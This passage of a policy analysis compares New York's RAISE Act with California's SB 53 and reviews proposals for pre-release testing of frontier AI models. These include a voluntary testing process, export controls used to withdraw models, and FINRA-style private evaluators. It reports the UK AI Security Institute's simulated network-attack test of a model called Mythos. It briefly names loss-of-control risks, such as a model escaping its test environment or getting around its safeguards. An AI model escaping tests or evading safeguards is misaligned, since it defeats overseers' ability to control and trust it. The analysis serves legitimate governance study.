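Frazier would say the $20 million figure is too low, because it omits the value of products that companies never built and because the cost would grow as other states passed their own versions. If ten states each imposed a separate $20 million burden without making anyone safer than one law would, the laws would have to reduce the probability of disaster by ten times as much to justify their cost: 20 percentage points for the smaller disaster and 0.2 for the larger. Salib would argue for a low figure, because companies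 could write their own plans and other states could copy New York's text.

Frazier and Salib disagree more deeply about whether the law would prevent anything. If labs only wrote longer reports, as Frazier predicts, the law wouldn't reduce the risk and would be a waste however large the potential disaster. Salib thinks making companies follow a safety plan would reduce the risk, but he gives no evidence of how much. In the $100 billion case, even a slight reduction would justify the law at many times its assumed cost.

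The case for the bill also depends on the alternative. If a federal law would reduce the risk twice as much but had only a one-in-four chance of passing, waiting for it would reduce the expected risk by half as much as passing the state law now. New York did not have to choose between the two, because Congress could still replace the state law later.

### From the bill to the law

California acted before New York. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier models, in 2024, but the state adopted a milder law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It also expands access to cloud computing for smaller developers and researchers, which Frazier wants government to do.

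AI companies and startups urged New York to move closer to California's law, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, a week after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). She signed it on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment was signed in March 2026, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier*. The table draws on the legislative texts and the comparison in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

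| | RAISE bill, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Ban on deploying a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

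The amendment deals with several of Frazier's objections. Under the text from the New York State Senate, a large developer must write, publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or misleads the public about the risks. Courts will have far less need to decide which safeguards are reasonable. A new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the law, and large developers pay its costs.

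By Frazier's test, though, the penalties got worse. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for any company above the threshold, so a large lab could more easily treat it as a cost of doing business.

Supporters of the original bill lost more. The amendments removed the general duty to adopt appropriate safeguards and the ban on deploying an unreasonably dangerous model. A company could comply by writing a weak framework and following it. The amended law probably costs less than the original bill would have, but it probably also prevents less harm. Although it is a state law, it is close to the "minimum transparency standards" that Frazier and Thierer said Congress might eventually set for some frontier systems.

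The patchwork of state laws has so far been milder than the two predicted. In their guide to the moratorium, they asked readers to imagine New York and Illinois each passing a frontier law. Illinois did pass one, and its drafters modeled it on the laws in California and New York, according to Dougherty (2026) in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Salib had expected this kind of copying. The reporting deadlines in New York and California differ but don't conflict, since a company that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. New York's new office can also accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if it is at least as strict.

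Frazier may yet be right about audits. The Illinois law requires a yearly independent audit of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). In September 2026, Newsom ordered California officials to speed up their own system for independent audits. If the states adopt different standards, labs could face the succession of state-specific auditors that Frazier described.

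The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and large developers must register by then. On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce it, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Frazier's doubts about capacity still look reasonable, since the office that administers the law got its first full-time employee only that September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Governor Hochul said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", which would go well beyond transparency.

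Salib's forecast about Congress has held up so far. Federal agencies addressed frontier models in 2026 by means other than legislation, but StateScoop reported that the bill to preempt state AI laws was still a discussion draft in mid-November.

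## Testing frontier models before release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. Between May and August, Frazier proposed two ways of testing models like Mythos before release. The first would be voluntary for labs, while under the second, federal agencies could stop a release.

### The Mythos test

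The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a preview version of Mythos by having it attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. The institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos finished the attack in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

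The network was a fairly easy target because it had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers gave the model network access at the start. A newer version of Mythos later became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

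### "Kicking the tires"

AI labs learn what a new model can do weeks or months before the towns and small businesses that someone might attack with it. Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wanted to give those defenders a head start. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, proposed a voluntary process with four steps:

1. A lab whose model has materially new capabilities gives it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, two or three weeks before general release.
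2. CAISI runs published, objective tests. If the model would expose infrastructure, governments or companies to cyberattacks, CAISI immediately tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
3. CISA's director decides whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", which is the legal condition for using extra powers.
4. If so, CISA uses its Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help public bodies and private companies find weaknesses, hunt for intruders and protect their networks.

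Ball and Frazier think labs would agree because the leading ones already let CAISI test their models, and because a lab would be blamed if it skipped testing and a wave of attacks followed. They imagine a lab releasing a powerful model days before the November elections, and people then claiming that someone had used it to hack the vote.

The plan puts research before rules, as Frazier had urged in 2024, and needs no new law. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group, endorsed it as an alternative to mandatory review.

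The third step looks weakest. Releasing a model makes cyberattacks more likely in general but doesn't point to a specific incident. Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a model like Mythos would probably qualify, but a cautious government lawyer might want evidence of an actual attack first. The plan also covers only cyber threats. If CAISI found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, there would be no equivalent fund to pay for defenses, and CAISI would have no power to delay the release.

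### Whether the president can compel testing

Ball and Frazier made the process voluntary partly because they doubted that the president could order labs to take part. They quickly dismissed two possible legal grounds for such an order, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would probably reject the stretched reading that either would require.

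Ball and Frazier spend longer on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden used in 2023 to require AI testing. (Trump rescinded Biden's order in 2025.) Title I of the act lets the president make companies put defense contracts first, and Title III lets the government finance the production of critical goods. Neither has much to do with testing AI models. Title VII comes closer because it lets the government collect information from companies. But Ball and Frazier say its usual purpose is to inspect books and records for weak points in the supply chain, and they doubt it extends to making a lab hand over a model.

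They end by predicting that a voluntary framework is "the one most likely to keep a mandatory one ...". Their list of legal powers didn't include export controls, which the government used against Anthropic five weeks later.

### The June order and the export controls

The White House drafted a similar voluntary scheme in May, but Trump called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, his former AI czar, had phoned him that morning, reportedly to pass on industry fears that voluntary review would become licensing. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) called the cancellation self-defeating for those who welcomed it. Alan Rozenshtein was then a law professor at the University of Minnesota and has since joined Anthropic.

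Frazier and Rozenshtein conceded that the draft's 90-day review would delay any lab that took part, that CAISI might lack the resources for it, and that a voluntary program could become a template for a mandatory one. Frazier usually treats drawbacks like these as reasons to reject a rule, but here both thought the cyber threat made them worth accepting. They warned that without an orderly process the White House would improvise after an attack, which they called "a recipe for overreach".

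Trump signed a revised order on June 2. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers could choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered. The order also stated that nothing in its section on this arrangement authorized mandatory licensing.

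On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employs, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He thinks Commerce probably relied on a type of letter that imposes a license requirement on one company immediately, without public comment.

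Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible, but stronger for some kinds of control than others. Export law fits a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. It is much less clear that the law covers use of the model over the internet, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also raises doubts that export law fits access to a model.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce official later told the House that there was no interagency review before the decision and that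 none was required. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary otherwise open to government oversight, concluded that the administration had built the "worst version" of a licensing regime, with no formal tests or agreed thresholds.

Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and both models were back on July 1. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

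Ball himself concluded that the voluntary program had become licensing. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a lab had to do to get approval. Adam Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress agreed, arguing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the steps together amounted to licensing, although no single step did. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

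The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders still couldn't tell which models the framework covered or whether labs could share those models with foreign governments.

On this evidence, Ball and Frazier's prediction failed, because the government forced two models off the market ten days after Trump signed a voluntary order. In Frazier's defense, officials had 60 days to design the framework and had barely started. Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026), a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, adds that the report about Fable went to officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. A working "kick the tires" period might have dealt with the problem before release.

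But the limits on presidential power protected labs less than Ball and Frazier suggested. Even if the president can't make a lab hand over a model for testing, a government that can shut the model down afterward won't have much trouble getting labs to volunteer. Frazier and Rozenshtein's warning about improvised overreach was more accurate, although the overreach came after Trump had signed the kind of order they wanted.

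### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American securities brokers. Its members fund it, and it writes and enforces rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2026 the administration was considering a similar body for AI, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) lists Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the other supporters. The idea appeals because an industry-funded body could pay industry salaries and update its tests faster than a federal agency.

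Frazier accepts much of the reasoning behind pre-release testing. In the abstract of his paper on the subject, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he lists cyberattacks, bioweapons, mass surveillance and loss of control, where a model escapes its test environment or gets around its safeguards. He considers such risks currently "inadequately mitigated". He also thinks the government can't assess them alone, because it has too few experts and its procedures are slow or arbitrary. He is much more specific here about what could go wrong than he was in his RAISE Act essay.

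Frazier worries that a private regulator won't stay private. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) begins with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which let stock exchanges largely govern themselves. SEC chairman William O. Douglas said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. Self-regulation then fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to change the exchanges' rules and review their disciplinary decisions. The private bodies still did much of the daily work, but the SEC increasingly controlled how they did it.

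Frazier expects the same pressures in AI. A private body that could keep a model off the market might cost a lab billions of dollars, and the Constitution limits how far Congress can give such power to private parties. Federal approval and appeals would bring back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid, but without them a private group would have government power without enough accountability.

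He cites the case of Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA tried to expel through a fast-track process. At a preliminary stage, a federal appeals court in Washington found that FINRA probably couldn't expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy writes that FINRA then changed its rules, and that a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge in April 2026. So the case seems to be a stronger argument for federal review before an expulsion takes effect than against having a FINRA at all. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) goes further, arguing that FINRA enforces federal law without the properly appointed officers that the Constitution requires.

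The history of securities regulation is less discouraging than Frazier makes it sound. The shift he describes took about forty years, he admits that some of it was justified, and Congress was responding to evidence that self-regulation wasn't working well enough. That process is close to the adaptive governance he recommends elsewhere.

### Frazier's specialized evaluators

Frazier wants Congress to charter several private evaluators, each responsible for one kind of risk and supervised by an agency that already works on it. In the Cato Institute essay, he suggests putting the cybersecurity evaluator under CISA and the biological one under the Department of Health and Human Services. Evaluators could also compete within a field, which he hopes would produce better tests.

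CAISI would decide which models are capable enough to need evaluation and set a minimum standard for every evaluator. It would also keep the supervising agencies up to date on what AI can do. The evaluators could test models, audit labs, issue provisional certificates and recommend fixes. A federal agency would make any decision to demand information, impose a penalty or block a release, or would promptly and independently review the decision before it took effect. Congress would set deadlines for these reviews and send disputes over exclusion to a designated federal court. It could also let a lab deploy a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

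The plan fits specialized systems well. A model that only designs proteins could skip tests unrelated to biology. But frontier models can write malware and answer questions about pathogens, so they would need approval in several fields. If four agencies review a model at the same time, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of meeting its deadline, the chance that all four finish on time is only about 66 percent. Frazier warned in 2025 that procedures that look reasonable individually can add up to paralysis, and his own plan runs that risk.

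Loss of control is a bigger problem because Frazier names it as a serious risk but doesn't say which agency would supervise the evaluators who test for it. No existing agency is an obvious choice. CAISI has the most relevant expertise, but under his plan it would set thresholds and minimum standards and wouldn't supervise evaluators. The simplest fix would be to let CAISI also supervise evaluators for risks that no other agency covers.

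### One regulator or several

Mark Thomas, who has been proposing a FINRA for AI since April, would give the job to one body. Its staff would examine how labs train and monitor their models, including those used only internally. A split version of CAISI would supervise the body, approve its rules and hear appeals.

Thomas proposes a governing board designed to prevent industry capture. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and a new candidate would need majority support from both groups. (FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry.) Only the board could remove its members, a protection Thomas wants because the president can now fire the heads of independent agencies at will.

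Frazier replies that letting one private organization write rules, investigate labs, judge disputes and impose penalties would give it too much power, and that Washington would soon take control of it. Thomas's plan partly confirms this, since the supervisor could write a rule if the private body didn't respond adequately to a request for one. But Thomas has the better answer to what happened in June, because Frazier would leave decisions to block a model with agencies that answer to the president. Frazier's plan would make political retaliation harder through statutory deadlines and court review, but these might not help a lab that needs its model back within a week.

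Capture could be worse in AI than in finance. Hoefer notes that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an AI body might begin with only a handful of labs. Splitting the work among competing evaluators doesn't reduce the risk. An evaluator with five labs as equal customers could lose a fifth of its income if it failed one of them, because that lab could move to a more lenient competitor.

Frazier recognizes that labs might shop for lenient evaluators. To prevent this, he relies on the federal minimum standard, public performance measures, and audits in which evaluators check one another. The supervising agency would step in if an evaluator repeatedly failed to find significant risks. That may work for ordinary security flaws, but missing a catastrophic risk even once could lead to disaster. He doesn't say who would choose or pay the evaluators. It would help if the agency assigned them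 to labs and tested them in advance with models it already knew were dangerous.

### Third Way's case for mandatory vetting

Mike Sexton, who wrote the Third Way memo, thinks Congress should require every frontier model to pass a review before release. Labs can leave a voluntary program whenever they like, and he says nobody would accept that for medicines or nuclear power. He also lists cars, but the comparison is poor because American carmakers certify their own vehicles.

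He is open to having either CAISI or licensed private auditors do the reviews, but he sees problems with both. CAISI would be easier for the White House to interfere with, while auditors paid by the labs might approve models without real scrutiny. He criticizes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that uses private auditors, because it doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. Under the bill, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then restrict the model.

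In May, Frazier's main objection to compulsory testing was that the president lacked the authority to require it. That objection doesn't apply to a law passed by Congress, which is what Sexton wants, and by August Frazier wanted legislation too. He doesn't say outright that labs would have to take part in his new system, but a federal minimum standard would do little if they could opt out.

Sexton writes that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing, and he wants at least $100 million a year. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so the current budget would pay for 15 of them and nothing else. Frazier and Rozenshtein had called CAISI's capacity an open question in May. Under Frazier's later plan, private evaluators would take over much of the testing, but CAISI would still have to set the thresholds, keep the minimum standard current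 and brief every supervising agency. The essay doesn't include a budget for this work.

The two also differ over what should happen while the government decides. Sexton would keep a model off the market until it passed. Frazier would consider letting a lab release it with temporary safeguards during an appeal, which could avoid months of delay for a harmless model. But if the model were dangerous, people could misuse it before the appeal ended, and a later ruling couldn't undo the harm. His plan also needs a rule for when the agency misses its deadline, because he doesn't say whether the lab could then release the model.
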